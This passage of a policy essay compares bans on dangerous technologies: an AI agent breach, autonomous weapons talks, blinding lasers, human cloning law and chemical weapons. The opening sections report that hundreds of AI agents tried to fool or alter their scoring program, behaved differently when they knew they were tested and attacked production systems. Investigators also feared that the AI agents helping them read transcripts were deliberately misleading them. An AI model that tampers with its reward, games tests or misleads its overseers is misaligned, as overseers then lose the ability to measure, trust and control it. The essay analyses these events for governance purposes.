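The ban on long-term planning agents would have given inspectors the best reason to look closely at this model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning and wanted persistence, and its training records would show both. People could still dispute what counts as "long". The breach also supports the most doubtful assumption in Cohen's argument, that a capable agent would tamper with its reward if it could. These agents spent days trying to fool or alter the program that scored them. The breach is weaker evidence for his conclusion, because looking for clues about a test is far less extreme than removing everyone who might interrupt the agent.

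Osogami's cap on unsupervised actions would have been hard to apply because hundreds of agents were sharing their results without a common controller, a problem he only partly solved.

OpenAI describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it almost certainly exceeded the treaty's limit and probably exceeded the threshold for the American pause. Either rule could have prevented the breach even if no one had known the model could hack.

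OpenAI's technical report says that the agents found new flaws, needed no continuous human direction and managed to "successfully attack hardened production environments". That is very close to the second condition for OpenAI's Critical threshold. Yet OpenAI had not rated the research model Critical, since it calls Astra the first model it has designated at that level. It may have had good reasons. The attack took hundreds of agents, some of the credentials were already public, and OpenAI stopped all use of the model on 25 July. But the framework rates models one at a time, which can miss what many copies of a model can do together.

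### What capability tests can prove

In July the agents knew they were being tested and behaved worse, because they were thinking about what the scorer would reward. The more common worry is that an agent will behave well when it recognises a test. After the breach, OpenAI built traps from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, in which an agent could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI credits better training for Astra's result and may well be right, but an agent that recognised the trap would also have scored zero.

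Results also depend on the evaluators' tools and settings. The 56 percent comes from tests without the safeguards in customers' versions, and OpenAI warns that it does not describe normal use. Astra's published hacking scores come from the special access that OpenAI gives to defenders, while the standard version would refuse much of the same work. A law that depended on whether Astra "can" break into a bank would have to specify which version. Under the framework, evaluators use the most capable settings with almost no refusals, and treat even that result as a lower bound because better tools might reveal more. It would make sense to test the strongest agents in groups as well.

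Some tests have also become too easy. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known flaws, so the test can no longer distinguish it from anything stronger. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the problems during training, and built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set and used two flaws that nobody had reported. But each problem is worth five percentage points, so if a law set its limit at 80 percent, one lucky solution could make a model illegal.

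ExploitGym has the opposite defect. If all 198 unsolved tasks were impossible, the highest honest score would be 700 out of 898, or about 78 percent. A regulator might then think a model that scored 78 percent had room to improve, when it had already solved every solvable task.

### What outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and they spoke with nine of the company's researchers. They could ask for more data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

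They also could not query the main model. OpenAI had cut off access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was prudent, but it prevented anyone outside the company from checking how the model behaved under other conditions.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the final report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They accepted free computing credits but no payment. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of the wording, though they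 stand by their findings.

The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A regulator would need those answers before deciding whether OpenAI could safely use a similar model again. METR has called for investigations that cover such causes and says a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and wanted the law to require it after serious incidents.

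The British draft would let an inspector demand access to an AI system and test it in secret. That power would be of little use if the company had already deleted the system as a safety measure. A ban would therefore need a rule for preserving dangerous models as evidence, with enough security that investigators could run them without repeating the breach.

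## Autonomous weapons and the attempt to define machine decisions

OpenAI could write its own danger threshold without anyone else's agreement, but governments that want to ban autonomous weapons need many others to agree. Since 2014, governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. All 128 member states have to accept every decision. They have agreed on a description of autonomous weapons but not on a binding rule.

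### Talks that any state can block

Member states held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2019 the group had agreed that international humanitarian law (the law of war) applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. A review conference in December 2021 ended without launching treaty negotiations (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’*, 2021). In 2023 states gave the group until 2026 to formulate elements of an "instrument". They did not decide whether it would be legally binding, which let governments that opposed a treaty take part.

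One government can also hold up the procedure. In November 2023 Russia objected to the presence of observers, so delegates held the whole annual meeting informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, Reaching Critical Will also reported. Geith (2026) found in *Lowest Common Denominator* that several great powers consistently oppose new rules and that weaker states respond by forming coalitions. Together, these practices make it harder for the sides to trade concessions, which is how consensus talks usually progress.

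The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In 2023, 164 states supported its first resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023)). In May 2025, 96 states attended consultations in New York, where they could also discuss police use of these weapons and their spread to armed groups. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that most states still preferred to work through the CCW. The resolutions put pressure on the CCW talks in Geneva but are not binding.

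### Which decisions the machine makes

In 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks continued. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains a working characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon system. It serves as a definition, though the group avoided calling it one.

The characterisation begins with a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components", so the parts don't have to be in one casing. A launcher on a truck, a camera on a drone and a computer in a command post could together make up one autonomous weapon. Treating them as one weapon is sensible, because an inspector who examined only the launcher would learn little about how the weapon chooses its targets.

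The combination must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target". A drone that finds six vehicles in a field and recognises three as tanks has identified possible targets. It selects one when it chooses which tank to attack, and engages it when it fires.

In 2025 India, Japan and Singapore wanted the text to require all three functions, because leaving out identification might cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom argued that selection already includes identification, and that listing it separately could make the category too narrow. For example, if a soldier labels three tanks and the weapon picks one, a manufacturer could claim that the weapon identified nothing. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair restored "identify" in the December text.

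Finally, the system must be able to do this "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". Setting the target's parameters doesn't count as intervention. A soldier who programs a drone to attack any tank of a certain model has not intervened, but one who approves each strike has.

Other cases are less clear. If a soldier watches the drone and could stop it but doesn't, the drone has performed all three tasks alone, so the characterisation should cover it. A soldier who approves 80 strikes an hour without looking at the screen has arguably intervened. Under the British draft bill, nominal human involvement doesn't count, but this characterisation has no such rule. Under another part of the rolling text, though, states should reduce "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

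States also argued about the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on it because it is in the group's mandate. Most others wanted to delete it, since a maker could claim that a weapon meant to wound people or destroy buildings was not lethal. The December text keeps the word but also covers weapons that can be used without killing anyone.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before that, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair recorded that states should read the words "is capable of" as governing the whole characterisation, so that it depends on what a system can do. The group had considered wording based on a system's design purpose or primary function but had not adopted it.

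He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". If officers choose a particular tank formation and the weapon picks targets within it, the weapon apparently falls outside the characterisation. It falls inside if they just tell it to attack tanks, without choosing a formation.

### A munition with a software switch

A loitering munition is a small drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Suppose a manufacturer sells one with two modes. In the first, it sends video to an operator, who picks a target and confirms the attack. In the second, its software compares the camera's images with stored pictures of tanks and attacks the first match. The operator switches modes on a tablet.

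An inspector who opened the munition would find the same camera, processor, radio and warhead whether the munition selects its own targets or an operator selects them. Inspectors can sometimes rule out autonomy from the hardware, because a munition with no sensors cannot search for a target. But a camera and a processor are not proof of autonomy, since an operator also needs the camera, and many remotely operated munitions use a processor to track a target the operator has chosen.

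| Autonomous mode | Is the munition "capable of" attacking alone? | Could an inspector tell from the hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Installed and switched on | Yes | No |
| Installed but switched off | Yes | No |
| Installed but locked with a code | Probably | No |
| Not installed, but available as a five-minute update | Unclear | No |
| Impossible, because the munition has no sensors | No | Yes |

The chair's reading helps with the second row. Under it, the army could not avoid the characterisation by promising to leave the mode off, nor could the manufacturer by saying that it had designed the munition for human operators. The fourth row raises the same difficulty as the phrase "can easily be modified" in the American bill, since a munition outside the category could fall inside it a few hours later.

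The inspector would need to examine the software to find the autonomous mode. Turkey accepted the September report on the understanding that it doesn't require anyone to share source code or training data. Even with full access, the inspector's finding would hold only until the next software update.

The characterisation also doesn't settle whether the munition is legal. Its autonomous mode might be lawful against tanks in an empty desert but unlawful in a town where the software mistakes buses for armoured vehicles. After an attack, investigators would have to establish which mode was on, but the munition would have destroyed itself and the army under investigation would hold the tablet's records.

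### Human control as a legal test

Some states argued for years that the law of war requires "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Others replied that the human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances. The chair tried to satisfy both with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and most states supported the term in 2025. The December text suggests several ways to ensure it:

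- keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses whether an attack is legal
- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its mission without a person's involvement, including through what it learns on the way
- making sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself
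- keeping it within a set perimeter and using it only against military objects

One commander might send ten munitions to patrol two kilometres of empty road for half an hour, while another sends 500 to search a province for a week. Neither approves individual strikes, but only the first can roughly predict what will happen. An investigator could check the area, time and number of munitions against the commanders' orders, which is much easier than deciding whether someone's control was "meaningful". Limits on these quantities resemble the cap on unsupervised actions that Osogami proposes for software agents. The text sets no maximum area, time or number, though, so most cases between these two would be a matter of judgement.

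States also disagree about whether the law already requires human control. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argue that the law of war does so implicitly. The United States considers human control useful guidance on how to obey the law, but not a legal requirement in itself. On the first view, the second commander could have broken the law even if every munition happened to hit a tank. On the American view, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander broke some other rule, such as the duty to take precautions against harming civilians.

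India and Israel asked whether people would need this control during design and deployment as well as use. When the chair presented the September report to a preparatory meeting, he described control and human judgement as a "requirement", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey had already stated on record that these references create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control. States had agreed on the wording but still disagreed about what it obliged them to do.

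### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most proposals now have two tiers. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict all others. Ship guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, which navies have used for decades, could stay in service under the second tier.

The first tier in the December text adds little to existing law. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects soldiers cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Putting the rule in writing could make it clearer, but a government that considers its drone lawful today would still consider it lawful afterwards.

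The ICRC (2026) working paper recommends a broader ban, on autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target humans directly. Inspectors with access to the software could look for such a weapon, for example by checking whether its stored target images include people. Software updates would still be a problem for them. The ban would also leave weapons that attack vehicles legal, even though they kill the people inside.

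The December text also had a paragraph against states manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair removed it on 3 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. A rule on manufacture would let governments act before anyone fires the weapon, rather than rely on a rule on use, which mostly helps investigators afterwards.

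### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that the law of war fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and said that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The claim about harm has some merit, since a weapon that recognised tanks more reliably than a frightened soldier could spare civilians, if it worked as well in battle as in tests.

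In a 2020 statement to the group, the United States asked whether people's concerns were about a type of weapon or about how soldiers use it, and gave the example of a missile that can select and engage enemy tanks (United States (2020)). The loitering munition supports the American position, since the same object can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. Yet the Pentagon's 2023 directive covers the design, development and testing of autonomous weapons, including guided munitions "capable of automated target selection" (text reproduced by CNAS (2023)). American officials evidently think that a weapon's capabilities can justify special rules before anyone uses it.

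Austria wants a protocol that separates acceptable from unacceptable weapons, because otherwise each country will interpret the law for itself. The ICRC warns that people who use autonomous weapons may not know who or what they will hit, which makes it hard to protect civilians. The UN human rights office fears that criminals and armed groups will obtain weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

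Opponents of a treaty are right that existing law applies. But each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and the December text only encourages states to share their review practices. A binding protocol based on that text would not fix this, because the text provides for no outside inspections. It would, however, give governments a clearer rule to cite when accusing another state of a violation.

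### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ran past its deadline, ending early on 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on new rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some governments objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "elaborate", its president told AFP (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)).

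The states agreed that the expert group would spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The states did not adopt a ban or a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude such a treaty by the end of 2026. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

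Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because states have moved from listing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, but any of them can still block the result in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Governments went outside the UN to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything the CCW is likely to produce, but it would probably not bind the countries that make the most advanced autonomous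 weapons.

### The ban on blinding lasers

A ban is still possible under the consensus rule. In October 1995 the members of the same convention adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons. It came into force in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China.

The protocol prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Blindness counts as permanent if it is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling, and the protocol equates serious disability with eyesight worse than 20/200 in both eyes. Members may not transfer such weapons to anyone, but the protocol does not forbid developing or producing them.

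This definition depends on what a weapon is designed to do, whereas the chair's reading of the autonomous weapons text depends on what a weapon is capable of. A laser that measures the distance to a tank may be capable of blinding a soldier who looks into it, but it stays legal because it wasn't designed to do that. Armies may also use lasers to damage an enemy's optical equipment, even if this accidentally blinds the person using it. They only have to take feasible precautions, such as training their troops.

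Under a design test, a state could easily excuse a powerful laser by saying it was built to destroy cameras. Inspectors would have to look at the laser's specifications, manuals and advertising. The case would have been fairly simple for the ZM-87, a portable laser that a Chinese company openly marketed in the mid-1990s as able to injure people's eyes.

Several things made agreement on blinding lasers easier than it is on autonomous weapons. The category was narrow, and the drafters did not restrict useful military lasers. Armies had barely deployed blinding lasers, and the Pentagon cancelled one of its main programmes the same month states adopted the protocol. Any eye doctor could recognise the injury, and most people found deliberately blinding soldiers repulsive. Autonomous weapons are a broad category, some armies want them badly, and the people they kill have the same wounds as those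 killed by a drone under human control.

States seem to have complied with the laser protocol, though it has no inspectors and little systematic evidence is public. No army is confirmed to have used a banned laser to blind enemy troops in battle. In the closest case, North Korea, which is not a member of the convention, reportedly aimed a ZM-87 laser at two American helicopters in 2003 without injuring anyone. States probably complied more because they had little need for the weapons than because they feared being caught. Armies can still block an enemy's vision with smoke or lasers that dazzle temporarily, so they lost little by giving up permanent blinding. They would lose much more by giving up drones that keep attacking after the enemy has jammed their radio link.

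## Human cloning, banned as contrary to human dignity

Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need a new rule, but almost all of them agree that nobody should make a cloned baby. Cloning is also the precedent closest in form to banning kinds of AI as incompatible with human sovereignty, because international bodies condemned it as incompatible with human dignity. Yet states never turned their agreement into a worldwide treaty, and the British law that ministers relied on to control cloning, read literally, didn't cover it.

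The debate began in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's egg, fused the egg with a cell from another sheep's udder, and triggered development. Dolly was genetically almost identical to the second sheep. Anyone who did the same with human cells could place the embryo in a woman's womb to produce a child (reproductive cloning), or take stem cells from it, which would destroy it (therapeutic cloning).

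### Dignity as a legal test

UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) followed that November. Under Article 11, states should not permit practices "contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning of human beings". The cloning example is clear, but the general test is hard to apply because the declaration doesn't define dignity. States and international organisations have to identify the other offending practices, with advice from UNESCO's bioethics committee under Article 24. That article mentions germ-line interventions, which are changes to DNA that a person's descendants inherit, only as something that "could be" contrary to dignity.

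The declaration also doesn't explain why cloning offends dignity. Article 2 requires respect for people's uniqueness, so the drafters may have objected to copying a person. But identical twins share their DNA, and Article 3 acknowledges that genes are expressed differently in different environments, so a clone would grow up as a separate individual. Stronger objections are that somebody would choose a child's whole genome in advance, or that doctors would risk the child's health to test the method. A ban based on safety should end once cloning is as safe as in vitro fertilisation (IVF), while a ban based on choosing the genome should stay. Governments could condemn cloning without settling on a reason, because they only had to agree that it was an example of a practice contrary to human dignity.

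UNESCO's declaration is not binding, but a 1998 protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine binds the countries that have ratified it, which do not include Britain. The protocol prohibits any attempt to create a human being "genetically identical" to another. Pattinson and Kind (2017) explain in *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning* that this means sharing the same nuclear genes. The definition describes the result, so it covers every method of cloning. It also covers clones that, like Dolly the sheep, differ slightly from the original because some of their DNA comes from outside the egg's nucleus.

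### The treaty that became a declaration

France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and their allies wanted it to ban therapeutic cloning too, because that destroys embryos. They also argued that nobody could enforce a narrower ban, because once laboratories could lawfully make cloned embryos, a private clinic could implant one, and no decent government would force the woman to end the pregnancy. Britain, China, Belgium and others wanted to keep therapeutic cloning legal under strict controls, since stem cells might one day treat diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's.

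In November 2004 the UN's legal committee abandoned plans for a treaty and agreed to pursue a declaration instead. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) calls on states to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" or with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would make the ban cover all human cloning, or "to the extent that", which would limit it to the incompatible forms and let each state decide which those are. South Africa's representative called the ambiguity deliberate and considered therapeutic cloning consistent with the text. Britain voted against the declaration because its reference to "human life" could imply a total ban.

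The Assembly adopted the declaration with the support of fewer than half of its 191 members. According to the United Nations, 84 states voted for it, 34 voted against, 37 abstained and 36 were absent. But the vote is a poor guide to what governments thought of cloning babies. China, India and France voted against the declaration while repeating that they opposed reproductive cloning. Norway had banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning at home, but voted against because the text lacked consensus. Singapore's representative complained that an initiative on which everyone agreed had been "hijacked", while Costa Rica's blamed a small group that rejected any reference to human life.

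Supporters of a total ban gave up a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, the one practice that everybody condemned. This made sense to them because a narrow treaty would have implied that making cloned embryos was acceptable as long as someone destroyed them. National laws show the same split. *Variations and voids* surveyed them in 2004, and Pattinson and Kind report that none of the 30 countries studied that year had permitted reproductive cloning, but 13 either permitted therapeutic cloning or had not clearly outlawed it.

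### How Britain's law missed cloning

British drafters tried to ban cloning seven years before Dolly was announced. Progress Educational Trust's *never mind the law on cloning* explains that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 ruled out licences for replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell. Dolly's makers replaced the nucleus of an egg, so the prohibition did not cover their technique.

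The Act's definition of an embryo caused a bigger problem. Anyone who wanted to create or use an embryo outside the body needed a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), but the Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". The Dolly technique, which British lawyers called cell nuclear replacement, involves no fertilisation. Read literally, the Act did not count a cloned embryo as an embryo, so anyone could make one without a licence.

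Even the technique's name was slightly wrong. Pattinson and Kind point out that Dolly's makers fused a whole cell with the egg, while the judges in the later court case believed that scientists transferred only the nucleus. If Parliament had defined cloning as the transfer of an isolated nucleus, the law might again have failed to cover the method used to make Dolly.

Ministers thought the Act already covered cloned embryos, and counsel had confirmed this in 1997, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament. The Pro-Life Alliance opposed all cloning and any destructive use of embryos. Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the group, asked the High Court to rule that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, which the group hoped would force Parliament to pass a complete ban. On 15 November 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Mr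 Justice Crane agreed that the Act did not apply to embryos created without fertilisation.

Parliament reacted within two weeks. The emergency bill completed its passage on 29 November, according to Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, then a health minister (Hansard, 2001). The Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years, to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", the feature that had put cloning outside the old law. But the Act did not restrict research, so Quintavalle had forced Parliament to legislate without getting the ban he wanted.

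### How the Lords repaired the definition

The Government also appealed, because Crane's ruling left research on cloned embryos unregulated. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the ruling on 18 January 2002, according to Hansard (2002). Dyer reports in *UK judges reverse decision on cloned embryos* that the judges thought they could "strain" the language of a statute if necessary to achieve Parliament's purpose. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached the same result in March 2003.

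In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, the Lords reasoned that Parliament had wanted to protect live human embryos outside the body, however they were created. They read "where fertilisation is complete" as fixing when protection starts, not as limiting which embryos receive it. They also found that cloned embryos met two tests from an earlier case on abortion. Under those tests, a court may extend a law to something new if it belongs to the same "genus of facts" as what Parliament had in mind, or if the law has a clear purpose that only an extension can fulfil.

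Lord Bingham illustrated the limits of this method with an imaginary law about dogs. A court could apply it to an animal that people only later came to regard as a dog, but never to a cat. Kelly (2024), in *Applying Laws Across Time*, argues that the Lords went beyond interpretation. The meaning of "fertilisation" had not changed, and a cloned embryo is not fertilised in any sense of the word, so it seems closer to the cat. Lord Steyn suggested either ignoring the words about fertilisation or adding "if it is produced by fertilisation" before them. Kelly regards both as rewriting the Act, although he accepts that the alternative, with no law regulating live cloned embryos, was a nightmare.

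Lord Bingham also said that Parliament couldn't have meant to exclude embryos made without fertilisation, because it didn't know they were possible. A commentary on the ruling, Progress Educational Trust's *shoddy judgement from law lords*, calls this "complete rubbish". The failed clause of 1990 gives that objection some support, since it shows Parliament had at least thought about cloning.

The Lords' approach kept the law up to date but gave people less warning of what was illegal. As Kelly explains, court rulings almost always apply to the past as well as the future. A scientist who made a cloned embryo in December 2001, relying on the High Court's ruling, could have learned a few weeks later that it had been a crime all along. Nobody was on trial in this case, because the dispute was about a regulator's powers. A court might be less willing to stretch a definition if doing so would send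 someone to prison.

### The 14-day limit

The same Act forbids researchers to keep an embryo alive after 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that happens sooner. The primitive streak is a band of cells that marks where the body's head-to-tail axis will form. This limit has caused much less trouble in court.

The limit comes from a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported to the Government in 1984. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop, and the British Medical Association had preferred 14. The committee chose 14 because the primitive streak forms at around day 15. Until then an embryo can split into identical twins, which makes it hard to regard as a single individual, and it has no nervous system, so it can't feel pain. These facts gave Parliament a reasonable compromise between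 people who wanted no embryo research and people who wanted more time, though they don't prove that an embryo acquires moral status on a particular day.

The limit is also easy to check, because an inspector needs to know when the laboratory mixed the egg and sperm and when it froze or destroyed the embryo. A scientist could falsify those dates, but nobody has to estimate what the embryo might be able to do.

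For decades the rule also barely restricted researchers, because they couldn't keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many journals and funders follow, took research beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work and recommended case-by-case review where national law allows it. In 2024 the HFEA backed an extension to 28 days, which only Parliament can grant. Earlier compliance is therefore weak evidence that scientists will accept a fixed limit once it blocks work they can do.

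Even this simple rule depended on fertilisation. The 1990 Act counted the 14 days from when egg and sperm were mixed, which never happens in cloning. In 2008, Parliament amended the Act to count from the day the process of creating the embryo began.

### Embryo models

That repair doesn't work well for stem-cell-based embryo models, which are clusters of stem cells that organise themselves into something like an early embryo, without egg or sperm. In 2023 a team in Israel grew models that resembled a 14-day embryo after only about eight days. If the law counted days from when the team combined the cells, the team could grow the models well past the stage at which research on an ordinary embryo must stop. Looking for a primitive streak would be more reliable, but researchers might design a model that never forms one.

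The 2008 amendments also replaced the 2001 Act with a wider prohibition. Nobody may place in a woman "an embryo other than a permitted embryo", and a permitted embryo must come from an egg and sperm. Allowing one kind of embryo and forbidding all others seems a good way to deal with unknown techniques, but it leaves a gap for embryo models. *Regulating embryo models in the UK* (2024) points out that the ban covers only embryos and that lawyers currently assume a model isn't one, so placing a model in a woman's womb could be lawful. The article recommends closing the gap, although no British doctor is likely to try this, because it would be dangerous and a breach of professional duties.

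A court might close the British gap by following the Lords' reasoning, if it decided that embryo models belong to the same genus as embryos. That could depend on whether a model can develop into a baby, and the only conclusive test would be to implant one. In 2023, Chinese researchers implanted monkey embryo models in eight females. Three showed signs of early pregnancy, but none of the pregnancies lasted. Australia's definition avoids the gap by covering anything with the potential to reach the primitive streak stage, and its regulator has applied it to some models. However, the regulator must then predict how far a cluster of cells could develop.

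Professional guidance has moved faster than legislation. A voluntary British code of 2024 forbids researchers to transfer embryo models into a womb. In 2025 the ISSCR updated its guidelines to require a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight for every three-dimensional model. It repeated its ban on implanting models and added a ban on growing one in the laboratory until it might survive as a baby. Neither the ISSCR nor the body behind the British code can prosecute anyone who ignores these rules.

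### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

Professional rules had already failed badly once, on the germ-line interventions that UNESCO had mentioned. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, so the girls gained little for the risk. A third edited child was born in 2019.

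In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social agreement. Chinese rules from 2003 prohibited the practice but carried no criminal penalty. A court later found that He Jiankui's team had forged ethics documents. Several American scientists knew about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. Disapproval made him work in secret, and he could do so because editing an embryo takes little more than an IVF clinic and inexpensive materials.

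China punished He Jiankui only after the gene-edited babies were born, and they may pass their altered genes on to their own children. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally, because China had no specific law against editing babies. A licensed doctor might have escaped that charge. Implanting a gene-edited or cloned embryo has been a crime in China since March 2021, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to research on gene editing.

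The rules may still have restrained others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to start pregnancies with edited embryos but would wait for official approval. He has not reported any births.

### Why nobody has cloned a baby

There is no confirmed case of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, claimed in December 2002 to have produced one but never provided a DNA test. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from the law, because scientists have also faced technical difficulty, weak demand and their colleagues' disapproval.

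Criminal law can't fully explain why there are no confirmed cases of human reproductive cloning. The United States has never passed a federal ban on it. Some states have, and the Food and Drug Administration claims the power to stop experiments, but a determined clinic could have moved to a country with weaker rules.

Technical difficulty probably explains more. Scientists have cloned over 20 species of mammal and have obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, so the early steps work in people. Producing a healthy baby is much harder. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. The Chinese team that announced two cloned monkeys in 2018 had transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers. When it used adult cells, both newborns died. A human project with similar odds would need many women to donate eggs and carry pregnancies that would mostly fail, and it would be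 hard to keep secret.

Scientists condemned both human cloning and the creation of gene-edited babies, and neither was a specific crime in China before 2021. A rogue scientist produced edited babies about six years after the CRISPR editing tool appeared, but nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has shown a cloned baby. This suggests technical difficulty does a great deal to prevent human cloning, though it is a single rough comparison and demand for the two techniques may differ.

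Demand is harder to judge. Most infertile couples can use IVF or a donor, so few need cloning to have a child. But people pay large sums to clone dogs and horses, and some grieving parents might pay to clone a child who had died if the method were safe. Disapproval also depends partly on the danger. Pattinson and Kind expect the almost universal condemnation to face "considerable political challenge" if cloning ever becomes as safe as IVF. Until then, we can't tell whether law and disapproval would be enough on their own to prevent human cloning.

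## Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

No international body inspects fertility clinics for cloned embryos. Governments trusted each other less about chemical and nuclear weapons than about cloning, because civilian factories and reactors can also supply an army, so they sent inspectors. They never did the same for biological weapons. Comparing the three weapons bans gives some idea of what inspection achieves and what it depends on.

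### Banning everything except permitted purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, or CWC, took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities a state holds must also fit the permitted purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

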